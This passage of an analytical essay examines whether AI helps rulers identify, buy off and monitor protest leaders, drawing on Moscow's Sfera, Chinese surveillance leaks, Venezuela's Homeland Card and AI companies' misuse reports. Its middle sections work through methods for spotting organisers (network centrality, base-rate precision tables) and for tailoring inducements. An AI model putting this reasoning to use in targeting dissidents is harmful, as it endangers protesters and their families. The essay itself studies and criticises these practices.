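The protesters can reduce this difficulty by having delegates negotiate a settlement and then voting on it. A settlement that most of them have approved is more likely to hold than one person's promise. South Africa's Freedom Front Plus, a small opposition party, consulted its grassroots organisations extensively to make sure that taking a government post would not alienate its supporters. The party did not stay independent of the government, but its members could not say that their leader had acted without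 their knowledge.

A vote also changes what the mayor must offer. If 300 protesters decide by majority, giving jobs to three of them wins him only three votes. He needs to offer something that at least 151 of them want, most obviously a lower water price. He could try to pay 151 people separately, but someone would probably talk, and if the ballot is secret he can't check whether they voted as promised. Kavasoglu's finding about parties that share decisions comes closest to testing this reasoning, but it concerns parties with statutes and committees. A street movement may not even be able to establish who is entitled to vote.

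Private offers are harder to make when negotiations are public. Thousands of people could hear whatever Ruto said in the audio discussion on X, so he could not easily have offered anyone a job discreetly. But public talks also show the police who the negotiators are, and both sides may avoid a sensible compromise because it would look weak. A less demanding rule lets delegates meet officials in private but requires them to report every personal offer. If the schoolteacher tells the meeting about the job offered to her nephew before he accepts it, the offer embarrasses the mayor instead of her.

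Fenner gives similar advice to parties that do decide to work with a ruler. The Wafd and Istiqlal damaged themselves by denying any tension between their principles and their place in the system. She suggests they might have done better to admit they had changed course and explain why. Some supporters would still have disagreed, but they would have had less reason to think the party was lying.

None of these rules prevents the members from accepting a deal that leaves everyone else worse off. The mayor could offer the market traders' association a lower commercial rate if it stays away from the roadblock. The association might discuss the offer openly, put it to a secret ballot and accept it by a large majority. Its leaders would not have betrayed the members who elected them, but every household in the city would still be paying double.

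## Can AI find the people who lead a movement?

The mayor could make the market traders an offer because their association has an office and a chairman, but many protests have neither. Officials in Shenzhen, wanting someone to bargain with, asked crowds to elect leaders. The young Kenyans who protested in 2024 refused to name any leaders. Better software might let officials identify leaders without asking the protesters.

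Software could recognise someone whose face or phone number is already on file, pick out the influential people in a protest under way, or predict who would lead a protest that hasn't started. A system that does one of these jobs well may be useless for the others. For example, a camera at a roadblock can be used to match a protester's face to his identity card, but the match doesn't show whether anyone there listens to him.

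### Recognising people already on file

Police already use facial recognition routinely. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes Sfera, a system in the Moscow metro that the authorities introduced as a more convenient way to pay fares. It draws on passport and other government databases. By 2022, police had detained 141 Moscow residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them. Many past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before large holidays, when no protest was planned.

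Chinese police traced people after the "White Paper" protests of November 2022, in which crowds held up blank sheets to oppose Covid lockdowns. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) write in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, that officers visited protesters at home and warned them not to protest again. Officers reached even people who had covered their faces and never spoken to the police. Police forces had bought facial recognition cameras, phone trackers and biometric databases over the previous decade.

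Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that AI can pick out future dissidents from a whole population, but agree that it can confirm who someone is when the state already has a suspect. Co-optation also requires knowing who leads the movement. If the cameras identify all 5,000 people at the roadblock, the mayor still has to work out which three to offer jobs.

### Popularity, bridges and authority

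An analyst can shorten the list by looking at who is connected to whom. Suppose a student's video of the roadblock gets 90,000 views. A bus driver belongs to two message groups, one for the market and one for the hillside district, and passes news between them. The shopkeeper posts only about twice a week, but the market closes on Friday when the shopkeeper suggests it.

The student is popular, which is easy to measure by counting views, followers or contacts. The driver is a bridge between two groups, and network researchers measure bridging by how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. If each group has 200 other members and only the driver belongs to both, he links 40,000 pairs of people. But he may only forward messages, and if he leaves, somebody else can join both groups in a minute.

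The shopkeeper has authority: other people act on what the shopkeeper says. This is harder to measure because it shows up in what people do afterwards, often offline. Even when the market closes after the shopkeeper announces it, the traders may have made the decision among themselves. An analyst would need to see many such occasions to tell the difference, and a five-week protest has only a few.

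The content of messages can also help identify leaders. People who co-ordinate a protest tend to discuss times, places and tasks, while others ask them questions and wait for their answers. A language model can summarise thousands of such messages faster than any team of clerks. However, it could mistake a volunteer who answers every question about parking for the leader if the real leader settles important matters in person and leaves no record.

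People also write in code, joke and say the opposite of what they mean. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors in China and found that companies still hire people to interpret satire, coded speech and shifts in what is politically sensitive. Those censors only have to decide whether a post is acceptable, which is probably easier than using such posts to work out who leads a group.

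The mayor's goal determines which of the three people he should look for. If he wants the road cleared, he needs the shopkeeper. If he wants to separate the market from the hillside, he might try the driver. If he only wants to make the movement look corrupt, the student is enough, because thousands of people would recognise the name. A system that ranks people by the attention they get will lead him to the student, who could not clear the road.

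### Officials who asked AI for names

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, apparently linked to a Chinese government entity, who asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. Another asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government. ChatGPT gave only public information, which did not include the answers, and OpenAI banned both users. The company thought the activity looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than an institution adopting it.

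A year later, some institutions had adopted AI for such work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Chinese officials used Anthropic's model Claude to rate the political sensitivity of social media posts and pick out possible targets for "control," which could mean coercive questioning or closer monitoring. A religious affairs intelligence office in China had replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

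In Mali, a consultant for the national security authorities used Claude to build a system that collects data from mobile phone operators and compiles dossiers on people. Anthropic banned the accounts involved in the operations it found, but Mali's government ran the system on other models.

These officials were using AI to choose people as well as to read about them. But someone who writes politically sensitive posts does not necessarily lead others. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI was making surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target. If officials used to overlook people like the shopkeeper, they may still do so, even though surveillance now costs less.

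Other cases concern tools that may never have worked. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes people who used ChatGPT to write sales material and fix code for a tool that would search social media for calls to demonstrate about human rights in China. According to the sales material, the tool's findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain, but OpenAI could not verify this. The code mostly relied on a version of Llama, a model from Meta that anyone can download, so a ban from ChatGPT would not have stopped the tool from running.

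OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes another group of users who asked for a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send risk alerts. They got about 500 words of general advice on storing data. The phrase "key persons" suggests they already knew whom they wanted to watch.

The companies can report only on people who used their products and got caught, so these cases can't show how common such searches are. But the cases suggest the work does not require the most powerful AI, because every surveillance case in Anthropic's report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus rather than the company's newer and stronger models.

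### What the neighbours tell the grid worker

Anyone who lives near the market might recognise the shopkeeper's authority, even if it doesn't show online. Chinese local governments employ "grid workers" who could notice it too. These workers watch small areas of a neighbourhood, called grids, and report incidents through an app. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, describes recent patents for feeding these reports into AI, together with video, sound and social media posts.

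A language model that could find the sentence "everyone in the market trusts the shopkeeper" among thousands of such reports would be very useful to the mayor. Most of the patents describe other tools. One, from the Fujian Police Academy, would use cameras, sound sensors and official reports to warn police that a crowd was turning into a "potential mass incident," the official term for collective unrest. Ryan and colleagues also found a 2023 procurement document for a town in Shanghai that required software to detect gatherings and raise an alarm. Such alarms can direct police to a gathering, but they don't identify the people police should talk to there.

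Other patents describe systems that score individuals. A university in Chongqing designed one for petitioners, people who ask the authorities to right a wrong by an official or another citizen. It would rate them as high risk if they had posted inflammatory comments more than three times in a month, gone without steady work for over a year, become homeless or not left home for at least seven days. Guizhou Normal University proposed using OpenAI's GPT models to predict incidents from reports of a person's personality, emotional state and exposure to "negative cultural influences."

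Measures like these would find people who are angry, poor or isolated. They might help officials who fear a lone attack, but someone who has not left home for a week is unlikely to be leading a march. The shopkeeper, who has steady work and talks to many neighbours every day, would probably get a low score.

### Predicting a leader before the protest

Some researchers have gone further and tried to predict political risk from people's ordinary behaviour. Much of the evidence comes from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for censoring and monitoring the internet. In September 2025, internal files leaked from Geedge and the MESA Lab, a closely connected research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. OODA Loop's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show* puts their number at roughly 100,000.

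*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) analyses minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams. The teams were exploring whether language models could combine location histories, social ties and browsing records into profiles of people deemed "harmful." The teams hoped to predict what these people would do next, and with whom.

In the 2024 files, the most recent in the leak, the researchers discussed a shortage of the chips that such models need. They then shifted towards knowledge graphs (databases of links between people, places and things) and looked for better ways to use their older chips. Barnes (2026), in *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk*, likewise reported that the company had struggled to develop the technology.

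Benson and Goldstein attribute the delay largely to American export controls, which they want to tighten. The timing fits that explanation, but the project may also have slowed because prediction is difficult. They acknowledge that the system's capabilities are unclear and that its predictions may be less accurate than its designers hope. The files are two years old, and a shortage of chips in 2024 may matter less now that capable models run on less hardware.

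Officials in Xinjiang have used a cruder kind of prediction for years. The region's Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects biometric, medical, location and communications data, mainly on the Uyghur minority. Sania and colleagues report that the technology that gathers the data is advanced, but that simple rules rather than machine-learning predictions determine whom to detain. Early versions wrongly classified some people as high risk, according to Ryan and colleagues, but police had orders to follow the system without question. Co-optation requires a more accurate list than mass detention does, because a mayor with three jobs to offer can't waste them on the wrong people.

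In the table, "deployed" means that officials have used a system on real people, and "prototype" means that someone was building or testing it.

| System | What it looks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sfera, Moscow | Known people in the metro | Deployed |
| Chinese officials' use of Claude | Sensitive posts and people to "control" | Deployed until Anthropic banned the accounts |
| Mali's dossier system | Information on individuals from phone data | Deployed on other models |
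| Xinjiang platform | People who match rules for suspicion | Deployed |
| Social media tool in "Peer Review" | Calls to protest abroad | Prototype, use unverified |
| Geedge's profiling research | People who might become "harmful" | Early prototype |
| Fujian Police Academy's method | Crowds that are forming | Patent |
| Chongqing and Guizhou scoring systems | People judged likely to cause incidents | Patent |
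| Monitor for "key persons" | Posts by people already of interest | Proposal |

More data may not be enough to predict who will lead a movement, because a system would also have to predict the grievance that starts it. A year before the price of water doubled, the schoolteacher had nothing to organise about, and her phone records would have looked like those of many other teachers with large message groups. She became a leader partly because the price rose and partly because she happened to run the group that people were already using.

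### When 99 per cent accuracy is not enough

Anastasopoulos and Lian object to prediction mainly because opponents of a regime are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a target, and a system is right 99 per cent of the time about targets and non-targets alike. A million people include 100 targets, and the system flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999, so only about 1 per cent of the people it flags are targets. Their own example is similar but has only ten real threats in a million people, which would reduce that share to about 0.1 per cent.

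Officials can respond by changing the score above which they treat someone as a risk. Raising it spares more innocent people but misses more opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this trade-off "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI cannot remove it.

China's Covid health codes used cut-offs to decide who could travel or leave home. After protests in 2022, the government abruptly relaxed its restrictions. The episode is weak evidence about systems that look for dissidents, because the codes were supposed to track the risk of infection and the government was also under economic and administrative strain.

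They also go too far in arguing that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic. If a more powerful system were right 99.99 per cent of the time, it would flag about 100 targets and 100 other people, so half of the list would be correct. The calculation shows how accurate a system has to be. Whether anyone can build one that accurate depends on whether future leaders differ detectably from other people, and the schoolteacher may not have done so.

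The objection is much weaker once a protest has started. Suppose 10,000 people take part and 100 of them are organisers. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time flags 99 organisers and 99 others, so its precision is 50 per cent. The system is no more accurate than before, but it only has to search the 10,000 protesters instead of all 1,000,000 people. The mayor's staff could check those 198 names by hand.

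It may be harder to reach 99 per cent accuracy inside a protest, though, because organisers are much harder to tell apart from other protesters than from people who never think about water prices. Other protesters go to the same places, share the same posts and complain about the same tariff. If accuracy falls to 90 per cent, the system flags 990 ordinary protesters along with 90 organisers. Narrowing the search further, for instance to members of planning groups, would make up for much of the loss.

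| Whom officials scan | Organisers among them | Accuracy | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 residents | 100 | 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 10,000 protesters | 100 | 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 10,000 protesters | 100 | 90% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 500 members of planning groups | 100 | 90% | 90 | 40 | 69% |

Officials can also check a long list before acting on it. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this creates a backlog and loses the speed that made AI attractive. The backlog may be smaller than they expect. The Chinese office that produces thousands of investigations a month could, at a rate of 3,000, work through all 10,098 names from the scan of a million people in less than four months. But the second check helps only if it uses new information. An AI assistant that rereads the same posts may well repeat the original mistake, whereas a grid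 worker who asks around the market could correct it.

Someone who wants to hire three people can also set a high threshold and accept missing most organisers. Suppose a stricter system flags only 40 of the 100 organisers but just ten of the 9,900 ordinary protesters. Four in five of the people it flags are then organisers, which is enough for three job offers. But the offers won't clear the road if the shopkeeper is among the 60 organisers the system missed.

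### When the wrong person gets the offer

A mistaken offer usually does a ruler less harm than a mistaken arrest. Anastasopoulos and Lian write about repression, where each error gives an innocent person, and perhaps the whole family, a reason to hate the government. If the mayor gives a job to someone who never organised anything, he loses a salary but gains a grateful employee. A ruler who buys off opponents can therefore tolerate more misidentifications than one who arrests them, so the calibration dilemma is milder for him.

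But each mistaken offer could also expose the scheme. A real organiser who accepts a job has a reason to keep quiet, because her neighbours would call her a traitor. An ordinary protester has no such reason and may tell friends or family about the strange offer. Suppose each person approached by mistake has a 5 per cent chance of making the offer public. With ten mistakes, the chance that at least one person does so is about 40 per cent. If the mayor approaches all 198 people on the list, 99 of them by mistake, the chance is more than 99 per cent.

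If the mayor's offers became public, they could damage the organisers as well as him. Protesters might suspect anyone who argued for going home, including people who had refused an offer. The offers would then fail if the mayor needs leaders whom the crowd still trusts. How well he can disguise an offer as an ordinary job vacancy depends on how he designs it.

News of the offers would also change how people behave. People who expect the police to arrest organisers try not to look like one, but they have a reason to if they expect the mayor to hire organisers instead. An ambitious student might start posting meeting times and answering questions in the message group, much as Chinese protesters learned that bigger disturbances bring bigger settlements. The system would then flag more people with little influence, and the mayor would pay some of them.

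### Hidden leaders, false reports and old data

Most people who know that the state is watching try to reveal less. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe citizens who wear masks, use coded language, leave their phones at home or move from public posts to private chats. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people know it is a target. A system trained to look for certain words or routes will miss people who have stopped using them.

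Evasion is probably harder for organisers than for their followers. An ordinary protester can leave her phone at home for an afternoon, but the schoolteacher can't run a message group without one. Organisers have to be reachable, so each precaution makes them a little less useful to the movement. An organiser who works mainly through conversations in a shop, though, loses very little by staying offline. Masks also failed to hide some of the White Paper protesters.

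Officials can also corrupt the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials may suppress alerts when their superiors demand stability and exaggerate threats when they demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems also have reasons to overstate how well their products work. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest over a banking scandal. A model trained on those codes would have wrongly classified such depositors as health risks.

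Records of past ringleaders may be no better. Lee's neighbourhood informants earned rewards for naming people, so they had a reason to name somebody even when unsure. A district office that depends on its stability fund has little reason to report that a dispute had no leader and would have ended by itself. A model trained on these files would learn whom officials blamed, though some of those people presumably did lead protests.

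Data becomes outdated partly because vocabulary changes, and companies can update vocabulary fairly cheaply. In the job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues collected, Chinese content reviewers typically earned between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840. Employers expected them to remove posts and also to improve the automated systems, for instance by flagging new slang and coded political references. Anastasopoulos and Lian may therefore exaggerate how far a surveillance system must lag behind the people it monitors, at least when only the vocabulary has changed.

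Changes in how movements organise are harder to keep up with than changes in slang. A model trained on factory strikes might look for elected delegates, which would be little help with a movement like Morocco's Gen Z 212, whose members voted online on whether to continue. A reviewer can explain a new slang word, but officials often never find out who led a protest, so they can't correct the model's mistakes.

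Successful co-optation makes it even harder to tell whether a system identified the right person. Suppose it flags the shopkeeper before the price of water goes up. The mayor offers the shopkeeper a job, and no protest follows. The shopkeeper may have been an organiser whom the mayor co-opted in time, or someone who would never have organised anything. The records look the same in both cases. If the mayor's staff count the lack of protest as a success and retrain the system on it, they will be training it on their own guess that the shopkeeper was an organiser.

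## Can AI tailor and enforce an inducement?

Once the mayor's staff have a name, they have to estimate what that person would accept, approach them, deliver the benefit and check that they keep to the deal. Governments already use digital systems for much of the delivery and some of the checking. There is far less evidence that AI can work out what an organiser would accept, or persuade them to take it.

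### What would each person accept?

A mayor who wants to pay organisers for restraint would like to give each one exactly their reservation price, the smallest offer that person would accept. Some online shops have the same problem in reverse. They want to charge each customer the most he or she is willing to pay, so they look for clues in past purchases or the customer's location and charge different prices for the same product.

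Suppose the engineer would accept 2, because he wants to work at the utility anyway. The schoolteacher would accept 5. The shopkeeper would need 11, because the shop would lose many customers. If the mayor has to make everyone the same offer, he must offer 11 to win all three, so he pays 33. If he knows the least each person would accept, he can pay only 18 in total.

| What happens | Engineer | Schoolteacher | Shopkeeper | Total |
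|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same offer | 11 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| Everyone gets an exact individual offer | 2 | 5 | 11 | 18 |
| The engineer and the teacher bluff | 6 | 8 | 11 | 25 |
| They find out what the shopkeeper got | 11 | 11 | 11 | 33 |

An exact offer fails if the estimate behind it is even slightly too low. If the staff wrongly put the shopkeeper's price at 10, the shopkeeper refuses, and the mayor has spent 7 on two other people while the shopkeeper, who can close the market, remains in opposition. The shopkeeper can also tell the neighbours about the offer. The mayor can come back with 12, but the shopkeeper has now learned that refusing raises the offer.

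Bluffing is a bigger problem for the mayor than for an online shop, because most online customers can't haggle. If an organiser suspects that the mayor's offer depends on what officials know about her, she has a reason to hide her debts and mention another job. AI can help her too, since she can ask a chatbot how much to hold out for.

The saving disappears if the recipients compare offers and the two who were offered less insist on 11. Keeping the offers secret would prevent this, but the three ran a protest together for five weeks and presumably still talk to each other.

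Each person's price also depends on whether the others have given up. The teacher might want 15 if she would be the only one to give up, but settle for 3 if the other two already had. A system that estimated each price separately would miss this, however much data it had on her.

AI can help collect clues about what a person might accept. Language models can often guess a writer's age, occupation or home town from posts that don't mention them, and government files may add details of income and relatives. But these facts aren't enough to predict how someone will respond to an offer. Two teachers with the same salary and debts may give opposite answers to the same offer, and some people would refuse any amount.

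A shop can find out what customers will pay by trying different prices on thousands of them, but the mayor makes three offers, probably only once. A national government could pool the results of many local settlements, and China's stability funds must have left a lot of paperwork. However, those files would show what officials paid, which may be much more than the recipients would have accepted. If an official kept some of the money, the recorded payment would also be more than the recipient got.

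### Changing a mind is not closing a deal

A chatbot could also make the approach. The best evidence on what chatbots can talk people into comes from two large studies of political persuasion, published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Models that had no personal information about the participants moved opinion by about 8.5 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of one model's effect remained.

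Personalisation increased persuasion by only 0.43 points. The researchers gave models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions nine further details such as age, gender and party. No version added more than a point. Instructing a model to give people new information added 2.3 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which could be a problem for a mayor whose opponents include an engineer who understands the tariff and could spot the errors.

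In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in three national elections. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opponents of a candidate moved around 10 points. Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign.

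Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to accept a bribe. Participants in these experiments gave up nothing by changing their answers, whereas the schoolteacher would have to give up the protest and perhaps her neighbours' trust. She might come to think that the price of water had to rise and still turn down the job, while the engineer might take the job and still think the price outrageous. A government could use such chatbots to make a whole city less angry about the tariff, but that would be legitimation rather than co-optation.

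The small benefit of personalising arguments is also weak evidence about personal offers. A good fact about the water supply may persuade most people who hear it, so a model gains little by tailoring it, but a job for a nephew is worth nothing to someone without a nephew. Personal information could therefore matter far more to an inducement than to an argument, though the experiments did not test this.

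Negotiation is closer to what the mayor needs. Companies already use chatbots to negotiate routine contracts, and Walmart has used one with some of its suppliers. A chatbot can hold hundreds of these conversations at once. But a supplier can put the terms in writing and go to court if Walmart breaks them, whereas no court would enforce the mayor's bargain, which both sides may later want to deny.

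The approach also has to be deniable. An official who knows the engineer can remark over coffee that the utility is looking for someone with his experience, then change the subject if he looks offended. A chatbot would have to put the hint in a message, which the engineer could photograph and send to the whole market.

### Food, bonuses and a QR code in Venezuela

Delivery is much easier to automate. Venezuela has attached benefits to a digital record for almost a decade through the Carnet de la Patria, or Homeland Card. The government introduced the card in 2016, according to the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Venezuela*, a digest of evidence for asylum cases. State television presented it as protection against the effects of American sanctions. Taipei Times (2018) reported that in 2017 the government hired the Chinese company ZTE to build a database and a mobile payment system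 for the card, as part of a $70 million effort to strengthen "national security."

The card carries a QR code and gives its holder access to the Patria System, an online platform that handles cash bonuses, subsidised fuel and food boxes. *Watch the Watchers* (2026), a study by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, reports that the platform can record a user's relatives, doctors, bank transfers, the other party to each transfer, and the people who borrow the user's car. Users have to keep updating their details and answering surveys to remain eligible. The platform's web address belongs to the ruling United Socialist Party rather than to a state agency.

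Records like these could help officials guess what someone needs. An interviewee told the European Union's asylum agency that they also cover people who never signed up, because relatives and friends list them (EUAA, *Monitoring mechanisms*). But the system is still mostly a database linked to payments, and the published accounts describe party workers and local committees, not AI, applying its political conditions.

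Turnout is the best-documented condition. On election days, the ruling party sets up kiosks called "red points" near polling stations, where its staff scan voters' cards or type in their details. DFRLab reports that the party calls benefit recipients who have not yet voted. Those who vote may get a bonus afterwards, and those who abstain may lose benefits. According to the Canadian digest, state workers told Reuters in 2018 that a manager had asked them to send photographs of themselves at the polls.

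The scan shows whether someone voted, but not how they voted. In 2018 a rumour spread that the QR code did reveal how people voted, and DFRLab says the rumour made some people feel more pressure to support the ruling party. Being offered a benefit may also encourage people to believe their vote can be monitored. *Does vote buying undermine confidence in ballot secrecy* reports that, in surveys from Mexico and several African countries, people who had been offered handouts were more likely to think politicians could monitor their vote. The surveys alone can't show which came first, because politicians may prefer to make offers to people who already doubt that the ballot is secret.

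There is also evidence that officials have withheld benefits from critics. The Canadian digest cites the United Nations human rights office, which continued to receive reports of this in the year to June 2021, and an International Crisis Group analyst who said that people considered disloyal had gone without food, medicine and housing. The government maintains that state institutions choose beneficiaries without discrimination. The testimony makes it hard to believe that this is always true, but it does not show how often officials refuse people benefits, or whether they consult the database when they do.

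A repeat election provides better evidence that politics affects who gets food. Researchers usually struggle to tell whether food wins votes or goes to people who already support the government. To address this problem, Rodriguez (2023), in a study later published as *How clientelism works* (2024), compared voters in two Venezuelan states. Barinas had an unexpected rerun of its governor's election in 2022, and Apure did not.

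The election made people in Barinas more likely to receive food packages. The increase was larger among moderate opposition voters and supporters of third parties, whom the government had some hope of winning over. The opposition still won the rerun. The government targeted these groups, but all recipients got much the same package, and Rodriguez's result does not show that any of them promised something in return.

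### When almost everyone has the card

The food programme is now so large that it looks more like broad than targeted co-optation. EUAA's *Applications* cites a survey of 11,352 households, which found that 81.7 per cent received the boxes in 2025. The boxes reached 87 per cent of households in extreme poverty and 63 per cent of those that were not poor.

Caracas Chronicles' *The Carnet de la Patria Can't Hold Us Down* (2018), an opinion article, argued that the card would stop working as a means of discrimination if everyone got one, including opposition supporters. The government could only afford to favour a few people, and the card would no longer identify them. This is right about the card itself, but each holder also has a separate record, so officials can give nearly everyone a card and still cut off one person whose record they dislike.

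The record does not supply the money for gifts, however. Another Caracas Chronicles article, *May 20* (2018), blamed the government's weak showing in that year's presidential election on inflation and falling oil production, which had made its gifts less effective. Penfold, writing before that election, seemed to consider the card more effective. He counted it among the tools of a government that had beaten the opposition heavily in 2017 despite unfavourable polls. Since the government had many other tools, including control of the electoral authorities, neither article shows how much difference the card made.

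The 2024 presidential election is harder to reconcile with the idea that such a system can buy a country's acquiescence. In *Venezuela’s Digital Repression and Surveillance System*, a memo to the United States Congress, Puyosa and Azpúrua (2026) call the election stolen. If they are right, a government that kept records on most adults and supplied food boxes to most households could not win a majority honestly.

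The system has outlasted Nicolás Maduro, the president who built it. American forces removed him on 3 January 2026, and DFRLab reported in March that the surveillance infrastructure, including the state's apps, remained fully operational under the acting president, Delcy Rodríguez. In July, Puyosa and Azpúrua put the number of registered users at about 20 million, roughly 90 per cent of adults, and wrote that people still had to register to get welfare. They added that the government used the platform to collect more data within two days of the 24 June earthquakes, when rescue work had barely begun. Aray (2026) reported in *Bonos de la Patria del 9 al 14 de noviembre* that the platform was still paying monthly bonuses to different groups in November.

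Puyosa and Azpúrua also wrote DFRLab's study, and the EU agency relies heavily on that study, so these sources do not independently confirm one another. They establish that the system still runs. It is much harder to tell from outside whether officials have used it to punish critics or abstainers since Maduro's removal.

### Checking that people keep their side

Voting is unusually easy to check because it happens on a known day at a known place. The schoolteacher's promise to stop organising is much vaguer. Software could detect if she started posting meeting times again or if her phone was at the roadblock all afternoon, but it would probably miss what she said to parents at the school gate.

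Mistakes in checking can also undermine the bargain. Suppose the city automatically stops a recipient's payment whenever a system detects a breach, and each month the system wrongly accuses 2 per cent of recipients who have kept quiet. Over a year, a recipient who keeps her promise has a 22 per cent chance of losing at least one payment. If she could lose the money whether or not she organises, she has less reason to stay at home.

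A human official can make the same mistake, but he can also ask her what happened. Perhaps she was at the roadblock because her bus goes past it. The city could have someone review every alert. That would prevent many of these errors but bring back much of the work the system was supposed to save.

Neighbours sometimes do the checking instead. Marggie Orozco, a 65-year-old Venezuelan doctor, got a 30-year prison sentence for sharing a WhatsApp recording that criticised the government and urged people to vote. DFRLab reports that members of her community council had harassed her and threatened to exclude her from social benefits before they denounced her. They could find the message without advanced software because people around her could hear it. AI could search many more messages, but it would still need access to them.

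### People who skim and people who persuade

Even Venezuela's digital system relies heavily on intermediaries. The Canadian digest describes local committees that assess what each household needs and deliver the food, and party workers who help people with blocked accounts. During the 2020 election, community leaders tied to the ruling party reportedly took people's cards and kept them until the holders had voted.

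A ruler has good reasons to want fewer intermediaries, who can keep part of the money, give the rest to relatives, or falsely claim to control a crowd. Neighbourhood informants like those Lee described in China also have to be rewarded. Direct digital payments remove some opportunities for theft, and a central record makes it easier to notice that two departments have paid the same organiser to stay silent.

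But intermediaries also give people a reason to comply. *Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout* (Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi, 2019) used survey experiments in Russia and Venezuela to compare appeals to vote from employers with the same appeals from party activists. People responded more strongly to employers, especially if they were afraid of losing their jobs or had close ties with colleagues. An employer can see who took the afternoon off and dismiss them. The experiments suggest that it matters who delivers the message, but they are only indirect evidence about buying off organisers because they measured reactions to imagined appeals about turnout.

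Suppose the mayor wants to offer ten people a benefit worth 10 each. A respected trader would persuade seven of them and charge a commission of 2.5 per acceptance. A chatbot would need no commission but would persuade only four. The chatbot costs a fifth less per acceptance (10 instead of 12.5), but it leaves six people, rather than three, who have refused an offer and can tell everyone about it. These numbers are invented, but the mayor could easily lose more from the extra refusals than he saves on the commission.

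The trader can also tell when somebody is bluffing, which would help with the pricing problem. He may know that the engineer has wanted to work at the utility for years, and that the shopkeeper's brother would never forgive a deal with the mayor. But to protect his commission, the trader may tell the mayor that the engineer is very expensive and split the extra money with the engineer.

Replacing intermediaries also risks turning them against the authorities. Many of them co-operate because the work brings small rewards and standing. If a mayor replaces them with an app, every neighbourhood will have well-connected people who have just lost an income and are angry with him.

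### Offices, promises and discretion

Better software does not give the mayor more jobs to offer. Seats on the utility's board are attractive partly because there are few of them. If an AI system allowed him to approach 200 organisers, he could invent 200 advisory posts, but the recipients and their neighbours would soon notice that the advisers had nothing to do. Newly invented committee chairs and ministries would have the same problem. He could offer money instead, but it would come from a budget that others also want to spend.

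Software also cannot make his promises much more credible. The organisers doubt him because he can stop paying once they have disbanded, and an app does not prevent that. Regular automatic payments might build some trust over time. He could even put the money in an account that pays the teacher every month and that he cannot control, but then he could not punish her for going back to the roadblock. If he keeps the power to stop her payments when she protests, he can also stop them when she has kept quiet.

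The mayor also needs to know when to overlook a breach. A month after taking the job, the teacher might complain in the message group about rubbish collection. A strict system would flag the complaint, but an experienced official might welcome it, because the teacher can better calm the next protest if her neighbours still think she speaks her mind. An AI model could be told to allow for this, but someone would still have to decide how much criticism from her the mayor could tolerate, and that limit might change after the next water bill.

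Finally, a system that tailors and enforces offers has to record them, which makes them harder to keep secret. A trader who makes deals over coffee knows only about his own contacts. In 2017, according to the Canadian digest, opponents of Maduro broke into the Homeland database and sent Reuters screenshots showing people's home addresses, whether they had attended Socialist Party events and whether they owned a pet. A similar leak from the mayor's system would show who had accepted his offers and what he had given each person.

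## With better information, do rulers buy opponents or arrest them?

A mayor who knows that a shopkeeper leads a protest can offer him a deal or have him arrested. Both require the same information, so better surveillance could lead to more private deals or more arrests. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, predicts more arrests and tests this on Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance at different times.

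### Why Xu expects arrests

Xu divides a regime's opponents into radicals, who dislike it most and are most likely to protest, and moderates, who are more numerous. A successful mass protest needs both, because radicals tend to start it and moderates make up most of the crowd. The ruler struggles to tell radicals from moderates because people hide their opinions when they fear the police. Xu calls this the vertical information problem. Citizens have a horizontal information problem, which is that they don't know how many of their neighbours secretly agree with them.

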